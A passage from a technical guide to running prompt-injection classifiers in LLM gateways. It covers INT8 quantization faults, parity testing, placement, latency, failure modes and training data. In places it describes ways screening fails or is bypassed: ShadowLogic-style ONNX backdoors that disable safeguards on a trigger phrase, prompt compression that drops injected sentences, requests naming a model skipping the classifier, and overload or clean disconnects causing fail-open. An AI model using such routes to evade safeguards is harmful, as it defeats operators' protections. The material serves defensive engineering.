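| HikmaAI, FP32 | 184M | 736 MB | 467 MB |
| HikmaAI, INT8 | 184M | at least 184 MB | 233 MB |
| *Prompt Injection Detector*, INT8 | 184M | at least 184 MB | 83 MB |

The INT8 sizes are minimums because a quantized file can keep some weights at higher precision. If the embedding table stayed at 4 bytes per weight, the file would take about 480 MB. A file below the minimum must contain fewer parameters than advertised or use less than a byte for some of them. It may still classify well, but test results for the full model wouldn't necessarily apply to it. A graph viewer such as Netron shows the size of each array, which is usually enough to identify why the file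 is smaller.

### How 8-bit quantization works

ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* defines quantization with the formula

value = scale × (q − zero point)

where q is the stored 8-bit integer. For integers from 0 to 255, the scale is (maximum − minimum) / 255, and the zero point is the integer that represents 0.

Suppose the activations, the numbers passing from one layer to the next, range from −2.0 to 3.1. The scale is 5.1 / 255 = 0.02 and the zero point is 100. An activation of 0.847 becomes 0.847 / 0.02 + 100 = 142.35, which rounds to 142. Converting back gives 0.02 × (142 − 100) = 0.84, an error of 0.007.

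A single extreme value makes every other value less precise. If one activation were 23.5, the scale would rise to 0.1, and 0.847 would come back as 0.8. Transformers are prone to such outliers, which is one reason quantization can damage them more than it damages other networks.

The weights go through the same process with their own scale, so the processor can multiply integers. If the weight is 0.05 and the weight scale is 0.002, the stored weight is 25. The product is (142 − 100) × 25 = 1,050, and multiplying by both scales gives 0.042, close to the true 0.04235.

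In dynamic quantization, the runtime measures the range of the activations on every pass. In static quantization, the developer measures the ranges once on sample texts and stores them in the file. This saves computation but represents the activations less accurately if live text produces different ranges. ONNX Runtime recommends dynamic quantization for transformers.

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested ONNX Runtime's dynamic and static quantization on DistilBERT, a small encoder trained to label the sentiment of sentences. Dynamic quantization changed the labels of 1.75% of 1,938 sentences and lowered accuracy by 0.93 percentage points. Static quantization changed 47% of the labels and lowered accuracy by 38 points.

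Dynamic quantization can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of shrinking an encoder that makes decisions in one pass, it changed about 30% of the decisions and lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 67.5%. That experiment used PyTorch's version of the method, so results with ONNX Runtime might differ. *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026), which also used PyTorch, reports losses below 1% with SmoothQuant, a technique that reduces the effect of outliers before quantizing. The accuracy loss depends on the network and the quantization method as well as the number of bits, so a good result for one classifier is weak evidence about another.

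Half precision is a much safer way to save memory than INT8. AgentGuard found no difference between its FP16 and FP32 files in injection probability to four decimal places. The half-precision settings in *Sirius-Tiamat* changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. An operator who mainly needs a smaller file can halve its size this way and avoid most of the problems INT8 can cause.

### When the same INT8 file flags everything

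An INT8 file can fail badly on the wrong processor, as a test by the Hugging Face user orel12 in *edge-guard* shows. The test used a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-xsmall classifier with 70.8 million parameters. orel12 set the threshold so that the FP32 model flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then ran a dynamically quantized INT8 version at the same threshold on two types of processor.

The ONNX file flagged 1.1% of harmless prompts on an ARM processor with instructions for 8-bit arithmetic, and scores moved by an average of only 0.001. On an x86 processor without VNNI, Intel's equivalent instructions, the same file flagged 100% of harmless prompts, and scores moved by an average of 0.43. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless text, fell by 0.24, so changing the threshold wouldn't have restored the original performance.

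An operator who tests the classifier only on known attacks could easily miss this fault, because a classifier that flags almost everything will catch most of those attacks.

The cause is an overflow in VPMADDUBSW, the instruction that x86 processors without VNNI use to multiply 8-bit numbers quickly. It takes two activations from 0 to 255, multiplies each by a signed weight, and stores the sum of the two products in a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. A single product always fits, because 255 × 127 = 32,385, but two can add up to 64,770. The processor then stores 32,767, about half the correct sum.

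Even moderate values can overflow. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra give the example 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900, which is too large. Zero points make overflow more likely because the instruction multiplies the stored integers and the software corrects for the zero point afterwards, so an activation of 0 in the earlier example enters the multiplication as 100.

Limiting the weights to 7 bits, from −64 to 64, prevents the overflow because the largest possible sum is then 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640. The drawback is that this roughly doubles the steps between possible weights. ONNX Runtime calls this option `reduce_range`, and orel12 reports that turning it on fully restored the classifier's performance.

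ONNX Runtime's documentation confirms the mechanism but says the overflow is generally not a big issue for the final result. It also says processors without VNNI will generally need `reduce_range` if the developer quantizes per channel, which gives each column of a weight matrix its own scale. orel12's file was quantized per channel without `reduce_range`. Per-channel scaling improves precision by stretching each column's weights across the full 8-bit range, but it also produces more large weights and so more overflows.

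Newer x86 processors avoid the problem with the VNNI instruction, which adds four products at once with no intermediate overflow, according to Intel's oneDNN guide. The ARM instructions likewise add products into a 32-bit total.

Developers can easily choose the wrong quantization recipe, because they have to know where the model will run. Hugging Face's *optimum-onnx documentation* lists separate options for ARM, AVX2, AVX-512 and AVX-512 with VNNI. HikmaAI used the VNNI recipe and recommends the resulting INT8 file for gateways. Anyone who downloads it for a server with an older processor should test it there first. In 2026, ONNX Runtime's *docs(quantization): clarify CPU parameter recommendations* corrected contradictory advice in the static quantization tool, which hadn't made clear how important `reduce_range` is for these processors.

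An INT8 file may not be faster on a CPU that lacks suitable instructions. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same INT8 image classifier on four CPUs. It was about twice as fast as the FP32 version on the two with suitable instructions, and at least 1.65 times slower on the two without.

Shin also found smaller disagreements between processors. At FP32, every pair he compared gave the same answer for all 1,000 images. With the same INT8 file, pairs that used different integer routines agreed on 958 to 965 images, while a pair that shared a routine agreed on all of them. Overall accuracy barely changed because each processor introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

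Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, however, found identical INT8 outputs on several ARM processors, including two types between which Shin found 35 disagreements. Their network in that test was much smaller and their software differed, which may explain the discrepancy. Both teams tested image models. Testing one machine of each processor type is the careful choice for an injection classifier that runs on a mixture of machines.

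### Testing the exported classifier

Publishers of converted models often repeat the original model's test results. Sovraine's *prompt-injection-onnx*, for example, lists the accuracy that Protect AI measured before conversion. This is reasonable for a correct FP32 export, but an operator still needs to confirm that the export is correct and that the gateway uses it properly. A parity test checks both by running the original PyTorch model and the gateway's version on the same texts and comparing each stage.

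The comparison should start with the token IDs. According to AgentGuard, some tokenizers outside Python add the start marker automatically, so a program that also adds one by hand gives the network two. One tokenizer file in the original PIGuard repository was only a short pointer to the real file, so AgentGuard replaced it with Microsoft's standard DeBERTa-v3 tokenizer. The maximum text length also needs to match, since orel12 uses 128 tokens and AgentGuard uses 512.

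Some models expect text in addition to the user's prompt. Bordair's detector expects each input to start with a tag identifying its source as typing, a document, an image or audio. The ONNX graph doesn't record this requirement, and Bordair tells developers to use its own software instead of calling the ONNX file directly.

When the PyTorch and ONNX versions receive the same tokens, their logits should match closely. AgentGuard found a maximum difference of about 0.00001 for PIGuard. An error of that size in each logit could change the final score by at most 0.000005, so it would affect a decision only if the score was almost exactly at the threshold. DanKau measured a maximum difference of 0.0000038 in one component. In DanKau's check of complete results, all 94 test cases kept their original label and scored within 0.05 of the original.

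Rane's results support holding FP32 exports to this standard. All 34 strict FP32 conversions of his five models, made with four conversion tools, reproduced every decision of the originals. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports a seemingly conflicting result, in which an image classifier scored 76.6% in Nvidia's TensorRT and 72.0% in ONNX Runtime, and attributes the gap to differences in precision, graph changes and the order of additions. Rane gave every runtime identical inputs and enforced FP32 arithmetic, so a gap of 4.6 points probably reflects differences in the setup more than an unavoidable effect of the format. An operator who finds a similar gap should look for an error.

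The operator should then check the labels with a clearly harmless prompt and a known attack. If the gateway reads the logits in the wrong order, it will block most harmless prompts and let attacks through. The configuration file can also list the wrong labels. Bordair's lists four classes (benign, direct, jailbreak and indirect), but the exported graph outputs only two logits, for benign and injection. Bordair explains that the longer list is left over from an earlier plan. A gateway that relied on that list would label every detected attack as "direct", and one that tried to add up the three attack classes would look for outputs that don't exist.

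An INT8 file's logits won't closely match the original model's, so the test has to compare decisions. The operator runs a large set of harmless prompts through the INT8 model on the processor the gateway will use and checks that the false-positive rate is close to the original's. They should also measure recall, since quantization can lower scores as well as raise them.

Sometimes a quantized model needs only a new threshold. *TamilEOT* (2026) studies models that detect when someone on the phone has finished speaking. Static quantization lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 4 points but its ROC-AUC only from 0.904 to 0.899. The model still ranked its inputs almost as well as before, so a new threshold could recover most of the lost accuracy. The larger model's ROC-AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.792, and changing the threshold cannot reverse that drop.

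Rane also suggests a quick test that finds changed decisions better than overall accuracy does. Before converting the model, the developer picks the 200 texts on which the original comes closest to changing its answer, then checks after conversion whether any of those answers changed. In Rane's experiments, the test caught all six text-model conversions that altered at least 0.5% of decisions and raised no false alarms on the eight exact ones. Using 200 random texts caught only four of the six. Rane's models choose the most probable class, so a gateway that blocks at a score of 0.9 should instead use texts that score close to 0.9.

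### Tampered model files

Loading an ONNX file is safer than loading some older PyTorch files, which can run arbitrary Python code when opened. But anyone who can alter the ONNX graph can still change the classifier's output.

The paper *ShadowLogic* demonstrates hidden backdoors in ONNX versions of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. The researchers added logic to each graph that turned off the model's safeguards when a prompt began with a secret phrase. They disguised the added operations as ordinary parts of the network and barely changed the weights. The security company JFrog notes in *ONNX-BACKDOOR*, its description of this type of threat, that the hidden logic usually stays inactive on normal inputs.

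*ShadowLogic* attacked models that generate text, but the same principle applies to classifiers. A tampered injection classifier could perform normally on every test prompt and still score any text containing the attacker's trigger as harmless. A parity test would miss this unless one of its prompts contained the trigger.

A checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, shows whether the file has changed since someone recorded the code. It detects later tampering and incomplete downloads, but it will still match if the publisher's original file contains a backdoor. Operators therefore also need to know where the file came from. DanKau makes this easier by listing the revision of the original model used for the export, so others can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

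Automatic downloads can undermine these checks. Bordair's software fetches its weights from Hugging Face on first use, so unless the operator pins the revision, two servers installed on different days could run different files. Operators can prevent this by keeping an approved copy in the company's own storage and verifying its checksum whenever the gateway starts.

The strongest protection is to export the model in-house from a recorded revision of the original weights. The operator then no longer has to trust whoever published the ONNX version, though a backdoor trained into the original weights would survive the export.

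## Where the classifier sits and what it adds to each request

A gateway can only block an injection if it waits for the classifier's score before it forwards the request, so the classifier delays every request it screens. Operators can run the classifier inside the gateway process, run it as a separate service near the gateway, or call one hosted by a remote provider. The choice affects the delay and determines what else stops working when the classifier fails.

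### Inside the gateway process

Gravitee, which makes API gateways, appears to run its classifier inside the gateway. *AI - Prompt Guard Rails* documents a Gravitee plug-in that scores prompts for profanity, sexual content, harmful intent and jailbreaks. The plug-in requires the Debian-based gateway image because the Alpine image doesn't support ONNX Runtime, and this requirement would make little sense if the classifier ran elsewhere. Gravitee also publishes *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-onnx*, a quantized ONNX conversion of Meta's detector, and tags it for AI gateways.

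The documentation gives a threshold of 0.8 and a default action of logging, so the plug-in blocks nothing until the operator changes that setting.

When the classifier runs inside the gateway process, the gateway calls it as a function, with no network connection to slow down or fail. But every running copy of the gateway needs its own copy of the model. An FP32 classifier based on DeBERTa-v3-base would take up about 15 GB across 20 gateways. The classifier also competes with the rest of the gateway for processor time, so a burst of long prompts can slow down requests that don't need screening. ONNX Runtime is native code, so a crash in it can bring down the whole gateway process.

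### In a separate service

Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, has an external-processing filter that sends parts of each request to another program. Envoy's *External processing service (proto)* says the two exchange messages over gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. By default, Envoy waits for the program to respond to each message. The program can let the request continue, change it, or send a response directly to the client.

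The vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source project that chooses a language model for each request, works this way and can also block attacks. According to Red Hat (2026), a filter written in Go receives each request from Envoy, classifies it and returns a routing decision, with no difference visible to the client. agentgateway's *vLLM Semantic Router* describes the same arrangement for another gateway, which calls the router before selecting a route.

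The operator must configure Envoy to send the request body, because the body contains the prompt. The vLLM Semantic Router documentation lists skipping the body as the fastest mode, but a classifier would then have no prompt to read. Envoy can send the body whole, once it has all arrived (buffered), or in chunks as it arrives (streamed).

A separate service can restart, scale up or move to a machine with a GPU without affecting the gateway, and several gateways can share it. The service's developers must then decide whether to run the classifier inside the service's own process or in another one. *From Monolithic to Modular*, by Flakstad, OneZero-Y and colleagues, describes both ways to connect the router's Go code to its classifiers. Linking them into the Go program minimises latency, while running them as another process keeps a fault in one from spreading to the other.

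vLLM Semantic Router's *Modularize native router model bindings and runtime capability contracts* (2026) lists Candle, a machine-learning library written in Rust, as the default, so an installation of the router may not use ONNX. ONNX Runtime is a separate option that supports CPUs and AMD and Nvidia GPUs.

### Behind a remote call

With Kong's *AI Lakera Guard Policy*, the gateway sends text to Lakera Guard, a commercial service that APISIX also supports. The operator doesn't have to run a model, but each request depends on a network connection and on how busy the provider is. The provider also receives the prompt, so a gateway that removes personal data before calling a language model should also remove it before calling the detector.

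A remote detector can leave some content unchecked, depending on the request format. Kong's plug-in inspects only the text segments of requests that mix text with other media, and it cannot inspect generated images.

The same mechanism can also call a classifier that the operator runs. Kong's *AI Custom Guardrail Policy* works with any guardrail service that accepts HTTP requests, and it can screen requests, responses or both. An operator could therefore put an ONNX classifier behind a small web server on the same network and keep the prompts in-house.

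### What the vLLM Semantic Router study measured

*98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the router on a server with one AMD MI300X, a data-centre GPU with 192 GB of memory. Two language-model servers shared the GPU. Most of the researchers work on the router or for AMD or Red Hat, so these are largely the developers' own measurements.

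The classifiers use mmBERT-32K, a multilingual model related to ModernBERT that accepts up to 32,000 tokens. Its size is reported as 270 million parameters, although Red Hat gives 307 million. Three versions ran at once in ONNX Runtime, one to detect jailbreaks, one to find personal data and one to identify the subject of the prompt.

For each setting, the researchers warmed up the system and then sent 10 requests, one after another. They did this two or three times, and the averages varied by less than 3% between runs. Every prompt was synthetic and contained an attack phrase, personal data and technical content. Ten requests can be enough for a stable average but are too few to show how slow the slowest request in a thousand would be.

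| Prompt length | What they timed | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500 tokens | jailbreak classifier | 780 ms | 14 ms |
| about 500 tokens | whole path | 803 ms | 22 ms |
| about 2,000 tokens | jailbreak classifier | 1,684 ms | 21 ms |
| about 2,000 tokens | whole path | 1,773 ms | 31 ms |
| about 8,000 tokens | whole path | 4,918 ms | 127 ms |

At 500 tokens, everything apart from the jailbreak classifier added only 23 ms on the CPU and 8 ms on the GPU. That includes Envoy, the gRPC exchange, parsing the request and choosing a model, so using a separate service must add even less. On a CPU, moving the classifier into the gateway would barely reduce the delay.

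The 780 ms probably overstates the latency of an injection classifier running alone, because the three classifiers were competing for the same CPU. The paper's hardware list leaves out the CPU model, so it's hard to know how the latency would differ on another server.

The researchers then reduced the time at 8,000 tokens in three stages.

| Setup at about 8,000 tokens | Whole path |
|---|---|
| CPU | 4,918 ms |
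| GPU with linear-memory attention | 127 ms |
| The same, with prompt compression | 62 ms |
| The same, with streamed request bodies | 50 ms |

The 98-fold speed-up in the title is 4,918 divided by 50, and most of it comes from moving from a CPU to a GPU. An operator who already has a GPU with efficient attention would get a speed-up of about 2.5 times from the other two stages.

### Linear-memory attention

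Standard attention compares every token with every other token and stores the results in a table, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the table's size. Liu and colleagues report that each classifier needed about 1.5 GB for this table at 8,000 tokens, 6 GB at 16,000 and 24 GB at 32,000. The language-model servers left only about 718 MB per classifier, so the classifiers ran out of memory at 8,000 tokens.

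FlashAttention gets the same result without storing the table. It reads the text in blocks and keeps only running values for each token: the largest attention score so far, the total of the exponentials in the attention formula, and the weighted sum of the value vectors. After the last block, it divides the weighted sum by the total. Memory use then grows in proportion to the text's length, although the processor still makes all the comparisons.

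ONNX Runtime already included FlashAttention for Nvidia GPUs, but not for AMD GPUs. The researchers wrote a new operator for AMD and a script that replaces each attention layer's chain of operations in the ONNX graph with a single node. The script also replaces the two-dimensional attention mask with one number per token, which is 0 for real text and −65,504 for padding. Adding −65,504, the lowest number FP16 can represent, to a padding token's attention score makes its weight practically zero.

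At 512 tokens, a classifier took 19 ms with either standard attention or FlashAttention, so FlashAttention would do little to speed up a classifier that reads 512 tokens at once. At 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention cut the time from 167 ms to 51 ms. It took 105 ms at 8,192 tokens and 756 ms at 32,768, where the standard version failed. The rewritten file is also less portable than a standard ONNX file because it runs only where the custom operator is installed.

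Sharing a GPU avoids the cost of a dedicated one, which Liu and colleagues estimate at $3,500 to $10,100 per server per year, depending on the memory needed. They put the router's total GPU memory at under 800 MB, including about 600 MB for the weights of all three classifiers. But the weights of one 270-million-parameter classifier take up 540 MB at FP16, so three separate classifiers should need about 1.6 GB. The 600 MB figure would be possible if the classifiers shared most of their weights.

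Flakstad and colleagues describe a design in which one base model runs once and small adapters specialise its output for each task. This offers little benefit to a gateway that runs only an injection classifier. In July 2026, the router's ONNX Runtime option contained only placeholders for this feature, so an operator should measure memory use before relying on the 800 MB figure.

### Prompt compression and the attacks it hides

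In the second stage, the router shortens each prompt to about 512 tokens before classifying it. The router splits the text into sentences and gives each one a score:

score = 0.20 × centrality + 0.40 × position + 0.35 × rarity + 0.05 × novelty

Centrality is high for sentences that resemble many others, and rarity is high for sentences with words uncommon in the rest of the prompt. Novelty measures how far a sentence is from the average of the text. Position is 1 at the start and end of the prompt and falls to 0.5 in the middle. The router always keeps the first three and last two sentences, then adds the highest-scoring others until it reaches the limit. The language model still receives the full prompt.

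Prompt compression uses no neural network and takes 9 ms for 8,000 tokens and 19 ms for 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, it reduced the jailbreak classifier's time from 127 ms to 10 ms, but the classifier then processed only 3.2% of the prompt.

Liu and colleagues measured how compressing prompts affects the jailbreak classifier's accuracy, using 384 prompts built from eight Wikipedia articles. They inserted an attack phrase into 288 of the prompts. The classifier detected 70.8% of these attacks in the full prompts and 56.6% after compression, so missed attacks rose from about 84 to about 125.

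The other two classifiers improved, with detection of personal data rising from 78.5% to 92.4% and subject accuracy from 53.1% to 61.2%. The researchers suggest that compression removes irrelevant text that distracts the classifiers. However, they chose the four weights using the same 384 prompts, so the gains could be smaller on new text. These weights also favour sentences typical of the subject, with only 0.05 given to novelty, the part of the score meant to preserve unusual sentences. An injected instruction in a long article is usually one of those unusual sentences.

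The paper's introduction says compression causes no loss of accuracy, but its discussion of the jailbreak result acknowledges a loss. The paper calls this loss acceptable because, in production, the router checks the full prompt for jailbreaks and personal data and compresses it only to identify the subject. The headline timings don't reflect that setup, since the reported jailbreak times of about 10 ms are for compressed prompts. In the paper's worked example, all the classifiers also read the compressed version.

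The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the production setup's latency without compression. The jailbreak classifier took 45 ms at 8,000 tokens and 127 ms at 16,000 without compression, compared with about 10 ms at either length with it. Adding the difference to the whole path raises the total from 50 ms to about 85 ms at 8,000 tokens, and from 108 ms to about 224 ms at 16,000. That is still far faster than the CPU, and skipping compression avoids the extra missed attacks.

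The June 2026 release makes it harder to tell what text reaches the classifier. vLLM (2026) describes several compression profiles, including one called "security" that is meant to preserve safety-relevant evidence. The announcement doesn't state that jailbreak detection is exempt from compression, and the "security" profile suggests that detection may sometimes run on compressed text. An operator can check by putting a known attack in the middle of a long harmless document and comparing the classifier's scores with compression on and off.

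### Streamed bodies and requests that name a model

In buffered mode, Envoy collects the whole request before sending it to the router, which then parses and rewrites all of it. The third stage streams the request instead, so the router can start splitting sentences and counting words before the whole request arrives. The router also extracts only the fields it needs. These changes cut the time from 62 ms to 50 ms at 8,000 tokens and from 142 ms to 108 ms at 16,000, but made no difference at 500.

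Streaming also introduced a case in which the jailbreak classifier never runs. According to Liu and colleagues, the router looks for the name of the requested model in the first chunk. If the client asked for "auto", the router collects the whole request and classifies it. If the client named a specific model, the router forwards the chunks without inspecting the body, which makes sense for model selection because the client has already chosen.

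Current documentation doesn't make clear whether the exception still exists. vLLM Semantic Router's *Streamed ExtProc and immediate responses* says the router accumulates the chunks and applies its usual steps at the end of the stream. It mentions no exception for named models, but its test requests all specify "auto". An operator can check by sending the same known attack once with "auto" and once with a named model, and seeing whether the gateway blocks both.

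Other gateways have similar shortcuts. By default, NetFoundry's gateway skips all its routing checks when a client names a model. Those checks only choose a model, but if an operator put an injection classifier among them, requests that name a model would skip it too. According to agentgateway's documentation, operators can let clients name models or require them to use "auto". Requiring "auto" would prevent this bypass, as would running the injection classifier as a separate step on every request.

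### What happens with 20 requests at once

Liu and colleagues also timed their classifier under load, with FlashAttention but without compression. The table shows the median time for one request.

| Prompt length | 1 request | 10 at once | 20 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 19 ms | 77 ms | 142 ms |
| 8,192 tokens | 105 ms | 601 ms | 1,058 ms |
| 16,384 tokens | 259 ms | 1,567 ms | 3,089 ms |
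| 32,768 tokens | 756 ms | 5,406 ms | 9,872 ms |

For 20 requests of 32,000 tokens, vLLM reports a 95th percentile latency of 14,862 ms, so one request in 20 took about 15 seconds or longer.

Throughput is the number of requests in progress divided by the time each one takes. At 512 tokens, the GPU handled about 53 requests per second one at a time (1 / 0.019 s) and about 141 per second with 20 in progress (20 / 0.142 s). Throughput rose by a factor of 2.7, but each request took more than seven times as long. At 16,384 tokens, the GPU handled only about 6.5 requests per second, even with 20 in progress.

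The paper gives a much lower figure of 231 ms for 20 requests of 16,000 tokens with compression and streaming, but this figure is calculated, not measured. It is the sum of the 108 ms measured for one request and the extra 123 ms that a load of 20 caused at 512 tokens. This assumes that the rest of the path doesn't slow down under load and that every classifier reads only the compressed prompt. The table above is a better guide for a router that checks full prompts for jailbreaks.

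### Why published latencies differ so much

Reported classification times range from under 10 ms to most of a second. Liu and colleagues' results alone cover this range for inputs of about 500 tokens, from 8.6 ms to check for personal data on a GPU to 780 ms to check for jailbreaks on a CPU.

A rough calculation shows that the range is so wide because the time depends on processor speed and text length. An encoder performs about two arithmetic operations per backbone parameter for each token, so a backbone of 86 million parameters needs about 88 billion operations to process 512 tokens, plus some for attention. That takes 440 ms on a processor that sustains 200 billion operations per second and 44 ms on one that sustains 2 trillion. A text of 128 tokens takes about a quarter as long.

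Lower precision can shorten the time further if the processor has suitable instructions. Batching, where the processor handles several texts together, often makes the published time per text shorter than the actual wait. If a batch of 32 texts takes 160 ms, the developer can report 5 ms per text, but each user waits at least 160 ms.

Reported latencies also depend on what the timer covers. Some figures include tokenization and network delay, while others cover only the neural network. Developers may also report an average, a median or a 95th percentile, and some figures are estimates. Liu and colleagues report about 10, 14 and 19 ms for one classifier at around 500 tokens on the same GPU, in three tests with different setups. In one comparison of compression methods, they set their measured 19 ms against estimates, based partly on model size, for four competing methods.

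An operator can avoid most of this confusion by measuring 95th and 99th percentile latency through the whole gateway, using prompts of realistic length at the expected load.

### Screening in two stages

A gateway can combine a fast classifier with a slower language-model judge that sees only the doubtful prompts. Suppose the classifier takes 15 ms and sends 5% of requests to a judge that takes 1,000 ms. The average delay is

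15 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 65 ms

The 65 ms is an average. The delay is 15 ms for 95% of requests and 1,015 ms for the 5% that go to the judge. If the classifier tends to send the judge prompts from the same people, such as security staff who write about attacks all day, the service will be consistently slow for them.

The judge also needs enough capacity. At 100 requests per second, it receives five per second and has about five in progress at any time. If the share of doubtful prompts rises to 20%, it has 20 in progress and the average delay rises to 215 ms, even though total traffic hasn't changed. An attack campaign could cause this, as could a new application whose harmless prompts the classifier scores as doubtful.

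LLM judges usually need much more hardware than classifiers. IBM's Granite Guardian, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, is more than 40 times the size of a DeBERTa-v3-base classifier. It needs about 16 GB of GPU memory at half precision, according to Traefik's instructions for connecting its gateway to the model.

A two-stage design can reduce false alarms, but it also lowers recall. If the classifier sends 90% of attacks to the judge and the judge detects 95% of those, the combined recall is 85.5%. The operator can lower the classifier's threshold to send more attacks to the judge, but this also delays more requests.

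To get these savings from two detectors, the gateway needs a rule that calls the judge only for some scores. agentgateway's *Multi-layered guardrails* describes guards that run one after another in the order of the configuration. In a plain sequence like this, a harmless prompt has to pass every guard, so almost all traffic would wait for the judge. NetFoundry's routing cascade uses the kind of rule that is needed. It accepts confident matches immediately and sends ambiguous ones to a classifier.

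### Timeouts and overload

The gateway needs a limit on how long it waits for the classifier, and the default may be far too short. Envoy's *External Processing Filter (proto)*, which covers the version of the filter for raw network traffic, gives a default of 200 ms per message. A classifier that takes 780 ms on a CPU would exceed that limit on every request. The operator will notice at once if the gateway refuses requests when the filter fails, because nothing gets through. If the gateway lets them pass instead, the application works normally but no requests are screened.

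A very long limit lets requests pile up if the classifier hangs. The vLLM Semantic Router's example configuration for Envoy sets the limit to 60 seconds, to leave time for the request body to arrive and for classification. At 100 requests per second, 6,000 requests could be waiting after one minute. HUMAN Security's *Envoy configuration* recommends 1 to 5 seconds for the company's own service. For an injection classifier, a reasonable starting point is somewhat above the 99th-percentile latency measured under heavy load.

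In its example settings, the router also rejects request bodies that are larger than 10 MB or take more than 30 seconds to arrive. The size limit offers little protection against slow classification. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 16,000-token prompt took up about 64 KB, so 10 MB would hold roughly 2.5 million tokens. The operator needs a separate token limit.

Delays grow sharply as a classifier approaches full capacity. If requests arrive at random and the classifier handles them one at a time in 15 ms each, the average time in the queue is

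15 × u / (2 × (1 − u)) ms

where u is the share of time that the classifier is busy. The wait is 7.5 ms when the classifier is busy half the time, 68 ms at 90% and 743 ms at 99%. Prompts of varying length make the waits longer. A gateway should therefore cap the queue and apply its failure rule as soon as the queue is full. Otherwise, the classifier can spend its time on requests that the gateway has already given up on.

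### Passing or refusing requests when the classifier fails

By default, Envoy returns a 500 error to the client if it can't connect to the external service or if the connection closes early with an error, according to HUMAN Security's documentation. An operator can set `failure_mode_allow` to true to let requests continue instead.

Setting `failure_mode_allow` to false makes Envoy refuse requests after an error, but this doesn't cover every kind of failure. According to Envoy's documentation, if the service closes the connection without an error, Envoy continues without it. A classifier service that handles its own crash by closing the connection cleanly would therefore let the request through. To prevent this, the service should return an explicit refusal when it can't produce a score. The operator can test this by stopping the classifier, making it hang, and making it return an invalid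 result, checking each time what reaches the language model.

The choice is harder when an attacker might overload the classifier on purpose. If the gateway then passes requests unscreened, the attacker has disabled the protection, and if it refuses them, the attacker has taken the application offline. Limits on each client's requests and tokens reduce both risks by capping how much of the classifier's capacity one client can use.

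When the classifier can't score a request, the operator can choose a different response for each application. Refusing the request makes sense for an agent with powerful tools, but a chatbot without tools could continue with an alert to the security team. The gateway could also fall back to a smaller classifier or a set of pattern rules to keep some protection. It should record every request it passes without a score, so that the operator can run the classifier on those prompts later and look for attacks that got through.

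## What the classifiers are trained on

Developers train injection classifiers mainly on public collections of attacks, mixed with larger collections of ordinary questions and instructions. Many of these collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can do well in training by recognising which collection a prompt came from, and then do much worse on text from sources outside its training data.

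### Where the attacks come from

Online games are a major source of training data. In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to get a language model to reveal a password. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) counts about 224,000 attempts in Mosscap, a related Lakera collection with eight difficulty levels. Tensor Trust comes from a game in which players write both attacks and defences, and Shire and Kim report that it contains more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. HackAPrompt comes from a public prompt-hacking competition.

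Players of password games such as Mosscap and Gandalf find out quickly whether an attempt worked, so their prompts show how people reword and combine tricks after a failure. But players are only trying to win the game, so they have no reason to write a fake invoice that tells an agent to forward files. The labels can also be rough. Fomin treats all 10,114 of his Mosscap and Gandalf prompts as malicious, so even a greeting typed to see how the game responds would count as an attack.

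Small labelled datasets contain both attacks and benign prompts. The deepset dataset has 546 training prompts, of which 203 are attacks, and another 116 prompts for testing. Deepset's own classifier has a reported accuracy of 99.14%, which is what one error in 116 prompts would give. Qualifire's benchmark has 5,000 prompts, 40% of them attacks.

Synthetic data fills gaps in human-written data. SPML pairs system prompts for imaginary chatbots with user messages, some of which try to break the chatbot's rules. A classifier that receives only the user message can't learn how it relates to the system prompt. Li and Liu found few attacks in formats such as CSV files, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 injections in 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files. But text from a single model tends to share a style, which a classifier can learn along with the attack.

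Other collections place attacks inside material that a model reads for the user. BIPIA, from Microsoft, inserts instructions into emails, code and tables. InjecAgent puts them in tool results, and LLMail-Inject contains emails from a public challenge. Training on these collections exposes a classifier to attacks that can be one sentence in a long, otherwise ordinary text.

Fomin's benchmark includes most of these collections. He limited most of them to 10,000 prompts, so the sizes below are those of his samples.

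| Collection | Prompts | Labelled malicious | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap and Gandalf | 10,114 | 100% | attempts to extract a password |
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95.3% | instructions in emails, code and tables |
| LLMail-Inject | 9,998 | 100% | instructions in emails |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 100% | instructions in tool results |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 40.0% | jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts |
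| deepset | 546 | 37.2% | overrides, political bias, harmless prompts |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0% | general instructions |
| Enron | 10,000 | 0% | company emails |

### Harmless text

Most of the harmless examples come from datasets built to train language models to follow instructions. An OpenAI model generated the instructions in Alpaca, employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, and volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant. These examples teach a classifier that an instruction isn't in itself an attack.

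Alpaca's licence forbids commercial use, but Dolly's and OpenAssistant's allow it, so a company that wants to sell a detector has to check the licence of each source.

These datasets resemble chatbot traffic more than modern gateway traffic, which also includes system prompts, tool definitions and whole documents. A classifier trained on few harmless examples of such text has little basis for classifying it.

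### What developers disclose

Protect AI says it trained the first version of its detector on a mixture of about 30% injections and 70% harmless prompts. For the second, it lists public datasets and says it also wrote attacks based on research papers, security competitions and feedback from LLM Guard's users. Meta says it trained Prompt Guard on public datasets, its own synthetic injections, and prompts from red-teaming (deliberately attacking) earlier versions of the model.

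Neither company has released the final training set, so outsiders don't know how many prompts came from each source, how the developers resolved conflicting labels, or what the private attacks look like. They also can't rule out that the training data included a public test set.

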